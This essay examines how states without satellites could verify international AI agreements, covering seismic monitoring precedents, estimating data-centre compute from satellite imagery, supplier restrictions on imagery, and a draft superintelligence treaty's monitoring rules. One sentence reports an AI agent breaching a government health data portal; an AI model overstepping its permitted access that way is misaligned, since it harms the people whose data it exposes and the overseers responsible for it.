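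These figures cover computers delivered and courses attended. They do not show how many of the new centres could examine a disputed event by themselves, and the CTBTO is still studying how much the centres use the data. A centre with two trained people can lose half its expertise when one of them leaves for a better job. The treaty partly makes up for this, because a party can ask for an expert analysis of a particular event and an explanation of the methods the staff used. That party would then depend on analysts in Vienna, but those analysts answer to all the members, and any other state can check their work.

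Civilian uses help keep the small centres open. Earthquakes are far more common than nuclear tests, and 22 states have agreements to use the network's data for tsunami warnings. A Pacific finance minister may be more willing to pay a seismologist for that work than for monitoring nuclear test sites such as Lop Nor.

### Why tremors are easier to share than photographs

A seismometer records whatever vibrations pass through the ground beneath it, whether they come from a nuclear test in North Korea or a nearby quarry, so nobody has to aim it. Members of the network therefore don't have to agree on targets or approve requests, and a suspected state gets no warning that it is being watched.

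The instruments are not secret. Universities and earthquake services use similar ones, and seismologists were exchanging readings long before the nuclear age. A published seismogram reveals almost nothing new to a foreign government about the equipment, whereas a reconnaissance photograph reveals how sharp the camera is and which places its owner cares about.

Owning the best sensor also brings less power in monitoring nuclear tests than in satellite monitoring. Seismic waves from a large explosion travel through the whole Earth and reach any country with a decent instrument, so a country gains little by keeping its own recording secret when dozens of others exist. By contrast, only one satellite may have passed over a suspicious truck at the right moment. The best sensor matters more for very small tests, because a single station close to the site may have the only usable record. The dispute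 of 2026 arose in this size range.

Governments have less to fear from what the network reveals about them. A seismic record of Ordan shows its earthquakes and mining blasts but not where its tanks are. Radioactivity data are more sensitive, since an air filter may reveal an accident that a government would prefer to hide. The Russian stations that stopped sending data in 2019 were radionuclide stations.

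Article IV of the test ban treaty commits the parties to examine satellite monitoring as a possible addition to the network "when appropriate", but thirty years later the network still has no satellite cameras.

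## What a state without satellites can learn about AI data centres

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. A foreign government that wants to know its size has to look at it, because it sends out no signal like the seismic waves that make an underground nuclear test detectable from other continents. Large data centres are easy to see from above. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need more land than 450 football pitches and enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. A government with no satellite can now buy a picture of the site, which it could not do for a Soviet missile base in 1978.

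### What image companies sell

Vantor, the American company called Maxar until 2025, operates about ten optical satellites. They can photograph the same place 12 to 15 times a day at a resolution of about 30 centimetres, according to takoekino.pro's *Украина сможет получать спутниковые снимки ситуации на фронте вдвое быстрее*, a Russian-language summary of a SpaceNews report. That is sharper than the half-metre images the UN experts thought necessary for identifying most weapons. Some pictures reach Ukrainian soldiers within 15 minutes.

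Satellite imagery costs from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A recent, sharp image of one site costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars. The federation calls this prohibitive, which is fair for a student or a local campaign group but not for a government. At $1,000 an image, weekly images of all 86 sites that Epoch AI covered in September 2026 would cost about $4.5 million a year. The UN experts expected an interpretation centre to cost several times as much to run, excluding the images.

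The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at a resolution of 10 metres, good enough to show when a builder clears a field or puts on a roof. Its Sentinel-1 satellites provide free radar images, and companies such as Finland's ICEYE sell sharper ones. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which records heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be sharp enough to show heat from chillers, substations and the walls of data halls, but treats it as a subject for future research.

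The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had to rely on American pictures of Yongbyon in 1993, now has its own team of satellite image analysts. Private researchers do similar work. Bellingcat, a group of investigators who use public sources, built a tool for finding war damage in Sentinel-1 data. Epoch AI buys existing pictures of data centres from Vantor and the European company Airbus, and sometimes pays for new ones.

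A government that wants to copy this work will probably find analysts harder to get than images. A trained imagery analyst with years of experience wrote the federation's study, and warns newcomers that interpretation is difficult. The EU Satellite Centre has about 150 staff, but a small state on its own might employ only five, who would also have to watch its borders and fishing grounds.

### When the supplier says no

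In March 2025, just after suspending intelligence sharing with Kyiv, the United States cut Ukraine off from a system that gave more than 55 partner countries access to commercial satellite images bought by the US government. The agency that runs the system said it was following the administration's directive on support to Ukraine. DW's *US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery* (2025) reported that Maxar, the main contractor, confirmed on 7 March that Ukrainian users had lost access. Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) reported that they began to regain it on 12 March, a day after talks in which Washington agreed to lift its restrictions on military aid.

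The suspension only withdrew a free service, just as Washington could have stopped sending pictures to France's proposed agency. Ukraine could still buy images directly from the companies, and Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) cites people in the industry who said the US government had never used its legal power to block such sales abroad. But Washington withdrew the service as part of a policy dispute, while Ukraine was at war and had come to depend on it.

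The restrictions of 2026 reached paying customers too. After the United States and Israel began striking Iran in late February, the American company Planet Labs delayed its images of the region by 96 hours and then by two weeks. In early April it stopped general distribution for the rest of the conflict, including of images taken since 9 March. According to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*, the company said it would "voluntarily withhold" the images at the US government's request and release some case by case. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, an American space policy group, told Space.com in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that no earlier restriction seemed to have covered so large a region.

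Vantor also limited who could order or buy images of areas where American and allied forces were operating. It said in a statement carried by SpaceWar that no government had required this. That may be true, but the US government is the largest customer of both firms, and they can guess what it wants. The analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs pointed out this commercial relationship in a New York Times opinion piece. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises their findings. The restrictions extended to Gaza and southern Lebanon, and Planet had restored only part of its service when they wrote in November.

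The US government also has legal powers to restrict high-resolution imaging companies on grounds of national security or foreign policy, according to Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026). A separate law from the 1990s has limited the resolution of the images of Israel that American companies may sell. More controls may follow, because the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to draft a new plan for regulating imaging companies with government contracts (Abdel-Ghani, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, 2026).

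The United States was concerned that Iran might use commercial images to target US troops. This is a serious reason to delay releasing images, since a day-old picture of a moving unit is of little use to a gunner, but a much weaker reason to withhold month-old pictures of a bombed school. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the policy achieved even its own aim, because Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places.

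Free European images are also subject to American requests. In July 2026 the Council of the EU ordered a 24-hour delay for Sentinel data over part of the Gulf of Oman after an appeal from Washington, according to a Ukrainian government page, *EU delays release of Copernicus images over Gulf of Oman* (2026). Bellingcat found similar unannounced delays over Gaza, Israel and part of the West Bank going back to March. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed in November that it restricted some images but would not say where.

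Most of these delays would have done little harm to the monitoring of data centres. A data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months to plan and build and stays in one place, so a picture two weeks old is nearly as good as a new one. Only a long refusal matters, such as Planet's in April 2026. The restricted area included the Gulf states, where governments and companies are building some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China. Planet was concerned about air bases, but a researcher who relied on its pictures to follow a construction site in the United Arab Emirates would have lost access too.

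A smaller party to an AI agreement would presumably want to watch both the United States and China. It would do best to buy images from companies in several countries, since Washington has no reason to stop Vantor from photographing Chinese sites and Beijing has no reason to protect American ones. It would then rely on each rival to expose the other, much as Tavia did when it needed a superpower to take an interest in its border. If both governments wanted privacy, it would have to turn to Airbus and other suppliers outside the two countries, but the Gulf of Oman decision suggests that Europeans sometimes agree to American requests.

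### Fans, generators and substations

Accelerators turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. This makes it possible to estimate the size of a data centre without going inside. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI looks for three things that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse:

- cooling units with fans on top, along the walls or on the roof
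- rows of backup generators, usually diesel
- an electrical substation

Analysts usually get a data centre's rough location from news reports, company announcements or permits, then search satellite images of the area. In one case, analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, found freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone could reliably find data centres from images alone, since many of the buildings look too ordinary.

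Once they have a sharp image, Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model built on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives the capacity of each unit. The power of the computing equipment (IT power) is then

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit for the building.

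The estimates are not always so accurate. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Product specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, although Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. However, Epoch AI had already adjusted the model to fit those figures, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

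Misidentifying a machine can produce a much larger error. Epoch AI's analysts at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model gave a power estimate of 1.5 GW, far too high for a building of that size. They noticed the error because they knew roughly what the building could hold. A less experienced analyst might have reported the figure to a minister.

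Other documents reduce the error where they exist. American data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the number of generators and the power of each. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, which put the power of each building between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

Local governments in the United States put many such documents online, while those in other countries often do not. Epoch AI lists regulatory filings among its evidence for *Google Omaha*, but company disclosures instead for *Huawei Horinger*, a site in Inner Mongolia. A government without satellites therefore knows more about American data centres than about Chinese ones, even if it buys equally good pictures of both. This partly penalises the United States for its openness, and an American negotiator could reasonably object to an agreement that relied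 on documents only one side publishes.

Images are particularly useful for checking companies' claims. In April 2025 Khazna, a Gulf data centre company, announced that the steel structures of its new site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and what looked like the steel framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images made it possible to question the claim.

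Aerial photographs revealed a permit breach at the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The authorities had offered Elon Musk's company xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 a hired aircraft had photographed 35. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists thinks a satellite could have found the original breach, which is probably right because the turbines stood outdoors in rows. Aerial and satellite images are much more useful for checking compliance with a rule on turbines than with a rule on training.

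### From megawatts to days of training

An agreement on AI might limit the compute a developer uses to train one system. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A convenient example of a limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs.

Suppose that a site draws 100 MW and that each accelerator accounts for 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers, cooling and everything else. The site then holds about 71,000 accelerators. If each can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and the training software keeps them at 40 per cent of that speed, the site performs

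71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

It would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days.

The assumed 1.4 kW and 10¹⁵ FLOP a second roughly match an Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, working with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI expresses the capacity of other chips in H100-equivalents. It counts 8-bit operations because it believes most of the largest training runs now use them. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ of these a second, so with 8-bit numbers the same 71,000 accelerators would need only about 20 days.

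Real sites contain chips other than H100s, so their power per H100-equivalent differs. Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, and Google's Omaha site has an estimated 199,000 on 237 MW. Epoch AI projects that Omaha will have 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. A whole site draws about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The table applies these figures to a site drawing 100 MW in total and still assumes 40 per cent utilisation.

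| Mix of chips | Site power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in 100 MW | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 2.7 kW | 37,000 | 40 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 1.5 kW | 65,000 | 23 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.57 kW | 176,000 | 8 |

The Horinger figure matches the first example only by coincidence. Counting 8-bit operations doubles the speed, but Huawei's chips need about twice as much power for the same work, so the two differences roughly cancel.

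A satellite observer would not know the inputs this precisely. A site with an estimated power of 100 MW and Omaha's present mix of chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days. If the power estimate may be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, the range is 16 to 32 days. If the observer also cannot tell whether the chips resemble Google's or Huawei's, the range widens to 16 to 56 days.

Utilisation adds more uncertainty. It depends on software and outside observers cannot see it, so the 40 per cent is an assumption. If it could be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent, the range becomes 13 to 74 days, with the longest time nearly six times the shortest. The truth probably lies well inside that range, because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either end. Knowing the owner also narrows the range. If the observer is sure that the site has Google's chips, the upper end falls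 to about 42 days.

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the rule. It doesn't matter for a rule about whether a site could pass 10²⁶ FLOP within three months, because the answer is yes at both ends of the range. The answer is even clearer for the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If they all worked on one training run, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a day or two, too quickly for any schedule of satellite passes to catch the violation.

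A cap on the size of a site would be easier to monitor, but sites near the limit would still cause disputes. Suppose an agreement limited each site to 100 MW of IT power and an analyst estimated that one site used 130 MW. The true value could easily be between 93 and 182 MW, so an accusation would be premature. The estimate would have to reach 140 MW before the chance that the site was within the limit fell to about one in ten, assuming overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. The analyst would face the same choice between false alarms and missed violations as the people who monitored Soviet missiles. Negotiators could make that choice easier by setting the cap well below the size that worried them.

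### What the roof hides

An image can show that a building is running. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* cites coloured smears on some of the cooling fans of a building at Horinger as one sign that it is in use. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so the blades of a turning fan appear in a different position in each colour. But the smears don't show what the chips are doing, because the fans turn in the same way whether the chips are training a new system, answering customers' questions or predicting the weather.

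The most important limit of satellite images for an AI agreement is that they show only a data centre's capacity to train a model, while a rule on training applies to the training itself. A Cold War treaty could count missile launchers without checking what was inside them, because a silo has few uses other than holding a missile. The owner of a data centre can change its use by loading different software, without changing anything outside the building.

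Even the user of a data centre may be unknown. AI companies often rent their chips from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and they keep many of the arrangements secret. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative". If an agreement limited what each developer could train, a smaller party might estimate a building's capacity correctly and still not know which developer's limit it counted towards.

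Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because they do not readily show the number of chips, their type or how much power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images still allow broad estimates of capacity and independent checks on construction. Epoch AI's work since then supports the federation on capacity. The sceptics are still right that the number of chips has to be inferred from power and ownership records, so the estimate is only as reliable as those records. The federation itself concluded that images were better for checking visible infrastructure than for measuring compute.

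Small sites are another gap. The federation's study dealt mainly with data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Epoch AI's cooling model also leaves out some large buildings, including those of Amazon's standard design.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI works mainly on the largest sites, with a lower size threshold outside the United States, and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the missing capacity is not necessarily secret. But a government that relied on this database could not tell how much computing capacity another country had in total, which it would need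 to know under an agreement that capped national totals.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect the problem to grow as developers get better at training one system across several sites. They think tracking chips would be more reliable than looking for hidden data centres. This seems right, because few companies make advanced chips and every chip passes through a factory and a sale. If so, the most important evidence for verifying an agreement is in company files, which satellites cannot photograph.

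### Sources that few states have

Signals interception, human sources and cyber operations could show what happens inside a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts national intelligence activities such as these among six ways to verify rules on large-scale AI, and lists satellite images only as a less robust supplement. An intelligence service might learn from an engineer or an intercepted message that a company had begun a prohibited training run. Few countries have a service able to do that in the United States or China, so the rest would have to rely on what others told them.

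Baker and colleagues acknowledge that third parties find such intelligence harder to verify. The United States might tell a smaller party that a laboratory in China had broken the agreement, and attach a satellite picture of the building. The smaller party could buy its own picture and confirm that the building existed, had working fans and drew about 200 MW, but this would not show whether the laboratory had broken the agreement. The smaller party would be in a worse position than the IAEA's Board in 1993, which at least had plutonium samples that the agency's own inspectors had taken.

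Access to chip sales records is also unequal. Chip makers publish their revenue, and Epoch AI uses such public information to estimate how many chips each large company owns. Only the sellers, and governments that require export licences, have the names and delivery addresses of most buyers. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, so its officials see licence applications that foreign analysts cannot. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government cannot know how China uses its chips without a rule that makes sellers identify their customers. China presumably knows more about what its own firms make and install, and it has no obligation to share that information.

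Access to these records does not depend on a space programme. Taiwan has only a handful of observation satellites, but its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Its government could in principle learn how many chips leave those factories each month, while France has reconnaissance satellites but can only estimate the number. Dutch and Japanese companies supply much of the equipment in chip factories and know where they have installed it. The Taiwanese, Dutch and Japanese governments could each share their records under an agreement in return for some of what others know. Kenya and Uruguay have no such records to offer, and they have access to little beyond commercial satellite pictures and free databases.

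## Draft AI agreements and monitoring for smaller parties

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to talk regularly about the risks of AI, but nothing they have announced would let any third country monitor either of them. Private researchers have drafted full agreements. One of the most detailed borrows the monitoring clauses of the ABM Treaty, and nearly all the information collected under it would go to the United States and China.

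### The state of official talks

At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They did not fully agree on terminology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

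The White House gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that it also left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks both governments must first make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The experts VOA consulted expected at most a system of incident notices, not a comprehensive agreement on governing AI.

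The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has suggested a wider agenda that could include uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Exchanging test methods would be useful, but it would not limit what either country may build, so there would still be nothing to verify.

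The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on guardrails, but better accounts do not support this. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Chinese statement promised more cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough and the United States had not yet issued a statement. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

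China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments, but it gave neither of them the power to monitor states.

The incident channel would not provide monitoring either, because each government would report only what it already knew. Other countries still have reason to want the same warnings. VOA notes that Australia found that an AI agent from the American company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal. Under the September arrangement, the United States would have a contact in China for discussing such a breach but no agreed duty to tell Australia. Governments addressed a similar problem in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, by adopting a convention that requires a state to notify the IAEA and any country that a release of radiation may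 affect. An equivalent duty for AI incidents would cost little and would not require anyone to share satellite images.

### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen treaty articles, with notes on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to human survival. Their agreement would stop the development of superintelligence until someone could show how to do it safely. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

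The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. It also requires owners to keep any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility declared to the agreement's technical staff. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

All parties would belong to a coalition with two organs, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. At first, the Council's only members would be the United States and China. They would appoint the technical body's director-general, approve inspections and set policy, and they alone would pay the regular budget. They would decide by consensus, and either could veto any decision of the technical body. The other parties would have no vote, but the Council could invite parties of its choice to its debates and show them sensitive information.

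Scher and colleagues defend this structure as reflecting who leads in AI. They also argue that the coalition can adapt its rules faster if fewer states have to agree, which matters in a fast-moving field. The Council could later admit other states, including those with "specific leverage over AI development". They say the Council emulates the "Board of Governors" of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has no board, so they presumably mean the IAEA's, which has 35 members from every region and can take votes. A council of two resembles the joint commission of the ABM Treaty much more closely.

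### The ABM clause, with cyber operations added

Article X copies the ABM Treaty's three duties on national technical means (NTM) almost word for word. But Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join, and most countries have no NTM of their own.

Unlike the ABM Treaty, the draft defines NTM, and the definition includes "cyber" capabilities. This is a large change, because a cyber operation may break into a data centre's computers, whereas a satellite only photographs the site from outside. If the non-interference clause protects such operations, a company that repairs a security flaw could be accused of obstructing foreign monitoring. The clause covers only monitoring consistent with international law, and many governments would say that breaking into their networks violates it. Negotiators would have to settle whether the clause protects cyber operations. The answer matters to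 a smaller party, which is much more likely to be the target of such an operation than to carry one out.

The technical body would have no intelligence service of its own. Scher and colleagues argue that no international organisation has ever had one of the necessary quality, and that none is needed because the danger of superintelligence already gives every state a strong incentive to watch the others. They may be right about the incentive, but it does not give a country like Kenya the ability to monitor other states.

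### Which information goes where

Each party would send the technical body a register of large chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. The body would also receive inspection results, whistleblower reports and any intelligence governments chose to contribute. It would have to pass all of this to the United States and China, since under the draft it "does not filter or withhold information" from them.

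The other parties have no such right. What they might receive is scattered through the text:

- While states gather their chips into declared facilities, the parties monitor the process and share information about it.
- In a dispute, the Council gives the complaining state "appropriate information in its possession".
- After the technical body tests a model, it may tell officials which tests it ran and give them a summary of the results.
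- The director-general may release more to the parties or the public if this might reduce the risk of human extinction.

Apart from the first, all of these leave the decision to the Council or the technical body.

Smaller parties would also reveal far more than they learned. For example, a French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would have to show its training code and data to the technical body, then get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, either of whom could refuse. The draft gives France no equivalent right to approve or refuse training runs in the United States or China. The two Council members would also interview researchers in other countries and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

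Under Article XIII, parties do not gain access to models they did not train, which gives France some protection. But the technical body can demand a copy of the French model, and Article X requires it to give the United States and China any information relevant to compliance. The draft does not make clear which rule would prevail.

The technical body's duty to tell the United States and China everything could also reduce what it receives. An American intelligence report on a laboratory in Shanghai would go to the Chinese government, which might work out who had leaked the information. The draft also tells the technical body to protect state secrets, which it cannot do in this case if it passes the report on. Washington would probably keep such a report to itself. Britain would have the same reason to withhold its own intelligence on China, and the parties without intelligence services would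 be left with even less information.

### A complaint by a small state

Suppose that Tavia, the invented country with no satellites, joins the agreement, and an engineer arrives there with documents showing that an American company is training a model above the limit at an undeclared site. This is fairly plausible, because the draft protects whistleblowers who approach any party and requires parties to offer them asylum or similar protection. These provisions are the draft's most useful ones for a state without an intelligence service, since an engineer may know things that no satellite could detect.

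Tavia notifies the United States, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A site drawing 100 MW could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten hours, before the first deadline passes. If the explanation is unconvincing, Tavia can ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors would have a right to enter within 24 hours of the Council's decision, but the Council decides by consensus and its only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. If Tavia accused its neighbour Ordan, it would need both powers to agree, and Ordan is allied to one of them.

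Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. The nuclear test ban treaty requires a majority in favour, but no single state can prevent an inspection under that treaty either. The draft would let either the United States or China block any inspection, including one on its own territory. Since the draft's Council also decides whether a party has violated the agreement, it could not find either country in violation without that country's consent.

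Neither power would probably submit to an inspection ordered by other states, and the draft relies instead on a harsher remedy. Under Article XII, a party with "credible evidence" of prohibited development may, as a last resort, sabotage a data centre or destroy it by military force. The other parties agree in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack. The attacker must publish its purpose, target and conditions for stopping, but need not publish its evidence. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, though an attacker with a seat on the Council could block any finding against itself.

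A smaller party would therefore have to promise to tolerate an attack, possibly on its own territory, that another state justified with intelligence the smaller party might never see. After the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, many governments would probably find this article the hardest to accept.

Smaller parties would also have little control over later changes. The Council can amend the agreement alone, though it must explain its amendments to the other parties and invite them to a review conference every three years. A party may leave on 12 months' notice, but it must first remove or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. To leave, South Korea would have to dismantle much of its largest export industry.

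### Other ways to divide the work

Baker and colleagues describe verification techniques and deliberately leave open who should use them. In their account, a "Prover" has to show a "Verifier" that it is complying, and the Verifier may be a government or a third party. Either a council of two or a joint agency could therefore use their methods.

One group of methods, particularly important to smaller parties, could in principle give many governments test results on an AI model without revealing trade secrets. A company would load its model, data and code into a secured computer that both sides had already examined. The computer would run agreed tests and release only a small result, such as pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

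They would still have to trust the computer. If American and Chinese engineers had both checked it, Tavia could reason that two rivals were unlikely to have overlooked the same back door. That is fairly good evidence while the rivals distrust each other, but weak evidence if they have privately agreed to ignore a limit. Baker and colleagues also warn that current versions can probably be hacked and that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the other devices they describe.

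A third possibility is an agency modelled on the IAEA, an idea that OpenAI's leaders and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, both endorsed in 2023. Its international staff would carry out inspections and interpret the findings, and a board of many states would vote on the result. But the IAEA's main task is to inspect states that have renounced nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to start with the two most powerful states, whose weapons programmes the IAEA has never had to inspect.

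| | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | An agency like the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects | The technical body, US and Chinese inspectors, national intelligence services | A government or third party, with help from devices on or near the chips | International inspectors, with tips from members |
| Who interprets | The technical body, and the US and China separately | The Verifier, partly through automatic tests | The agency's staff |
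| Who sees the data | The US and China see everything, others see what they are shown | Open, but tests can release only a result | The staff, with reports to the board |
| Who judges | The US and China, by consensus | Open | A board of many states, by vote |

### Why smaller parties might deserve more

Scher and colleagues argue that the United States and China will each insist on verification based on their own analysis, because neither would trust the other or a technical body without it. This is surely right, but the same reasoning applies to Brazil or Indonesia, which would also give up something valuable and would have reason to distrust at least the United States and China. The Dutch argued in 1979 that treaty parties without satellites need a source of evidence, and their argument therefore applies to AI as well.

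It matters whether the smaller parties are convinced, because some of them control parts of the AI chip supply chain, and the draft depends on monitoring the factories involved. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips used for AI. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print such chips, and two or three companies dominate the memory that goes with them.

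It would also require much more than access from their host governments. The Council could limit the number of AI chips the world makes each year. It would have to approve every sale of AI chipmaking equipment, even between two parties, so the Netherlands would need American and Chinese consent to sell an ASML machine to Germany. A government that gave up this much control over its main high-technology export could reasonably demand access to the monitoring data, or a seat on the Council.

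The drafters allow for such a bargain but do not describe one. The IAEA offers a precedent. Its statute, written in the 1950s, reserved seats on the board for producers of uranium and similar materials, including Belgium and Portugal. Chips and lithography machines are at least as important to AI as uranium was to nuclear power.

Taiwan is the exception, since China would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the three-way agreement with the United States under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants. This would give inspectors access to TSMC. Taiwan's factories would supply some of the most important evidence, but Taiwan would have even less claim to the results than an ordinary party.

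States that host data centres have a weaker bargaining position. Baker and colleagues worry that a host might misuse the chips on its territory or rent them to another state trying to evade the rules. One of their remedies is to use export controls and energy policy to keep chips in cooperative countries. The United States already uses export controls. On 16 November 2026 it announced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

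A host government cannot easily bargain with the country that decides whether it gets any chips. Once a data centre is running, though, the host can send an official into the building, demand the electricity bills and ask who rents the servers. Scher and colleagues mention a version of their agreement in which the leading states move important AI infrastructure into third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew from the agreement. The hosts would then be enforcing the agreement, so it would be very odd to deny them the evidence of a violation.

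Wider access could also make accusations more effective, though neither Scher and colleagues nor Baker and colleagues develop this argument. The draft relies on sanctions before force, and sanctions work badly if few countries apply them. Indonesia's government is unlikely to sacrifice trade with China because of an American intelligence summary, but it might if its own officials had seen the inspection report. The nuclear record offers some support for this. When the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2026, both sides appealed to data from the shared monitoring network because other governments had the same data. But independent findings do not always prevail. The IAEA exposed forged documents in 2003, and this did not stop the invasion of Iraq.

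### Why the leading states might refuse

The draft assumes that an agreement needs to satisfy the United States and China above all. Scher and colleagues expect that if the two lead, almost every other country will follow, through persuasion, access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, sanctions. They may well be right that other countries would join, but the argument is less convincing for compliance, because the draft needs those governments to find chips on their own territory, including small clusters that foreign intelligence services cannot see. A government that joined under pressure and learned little from the agreement would have little reason to search hard.

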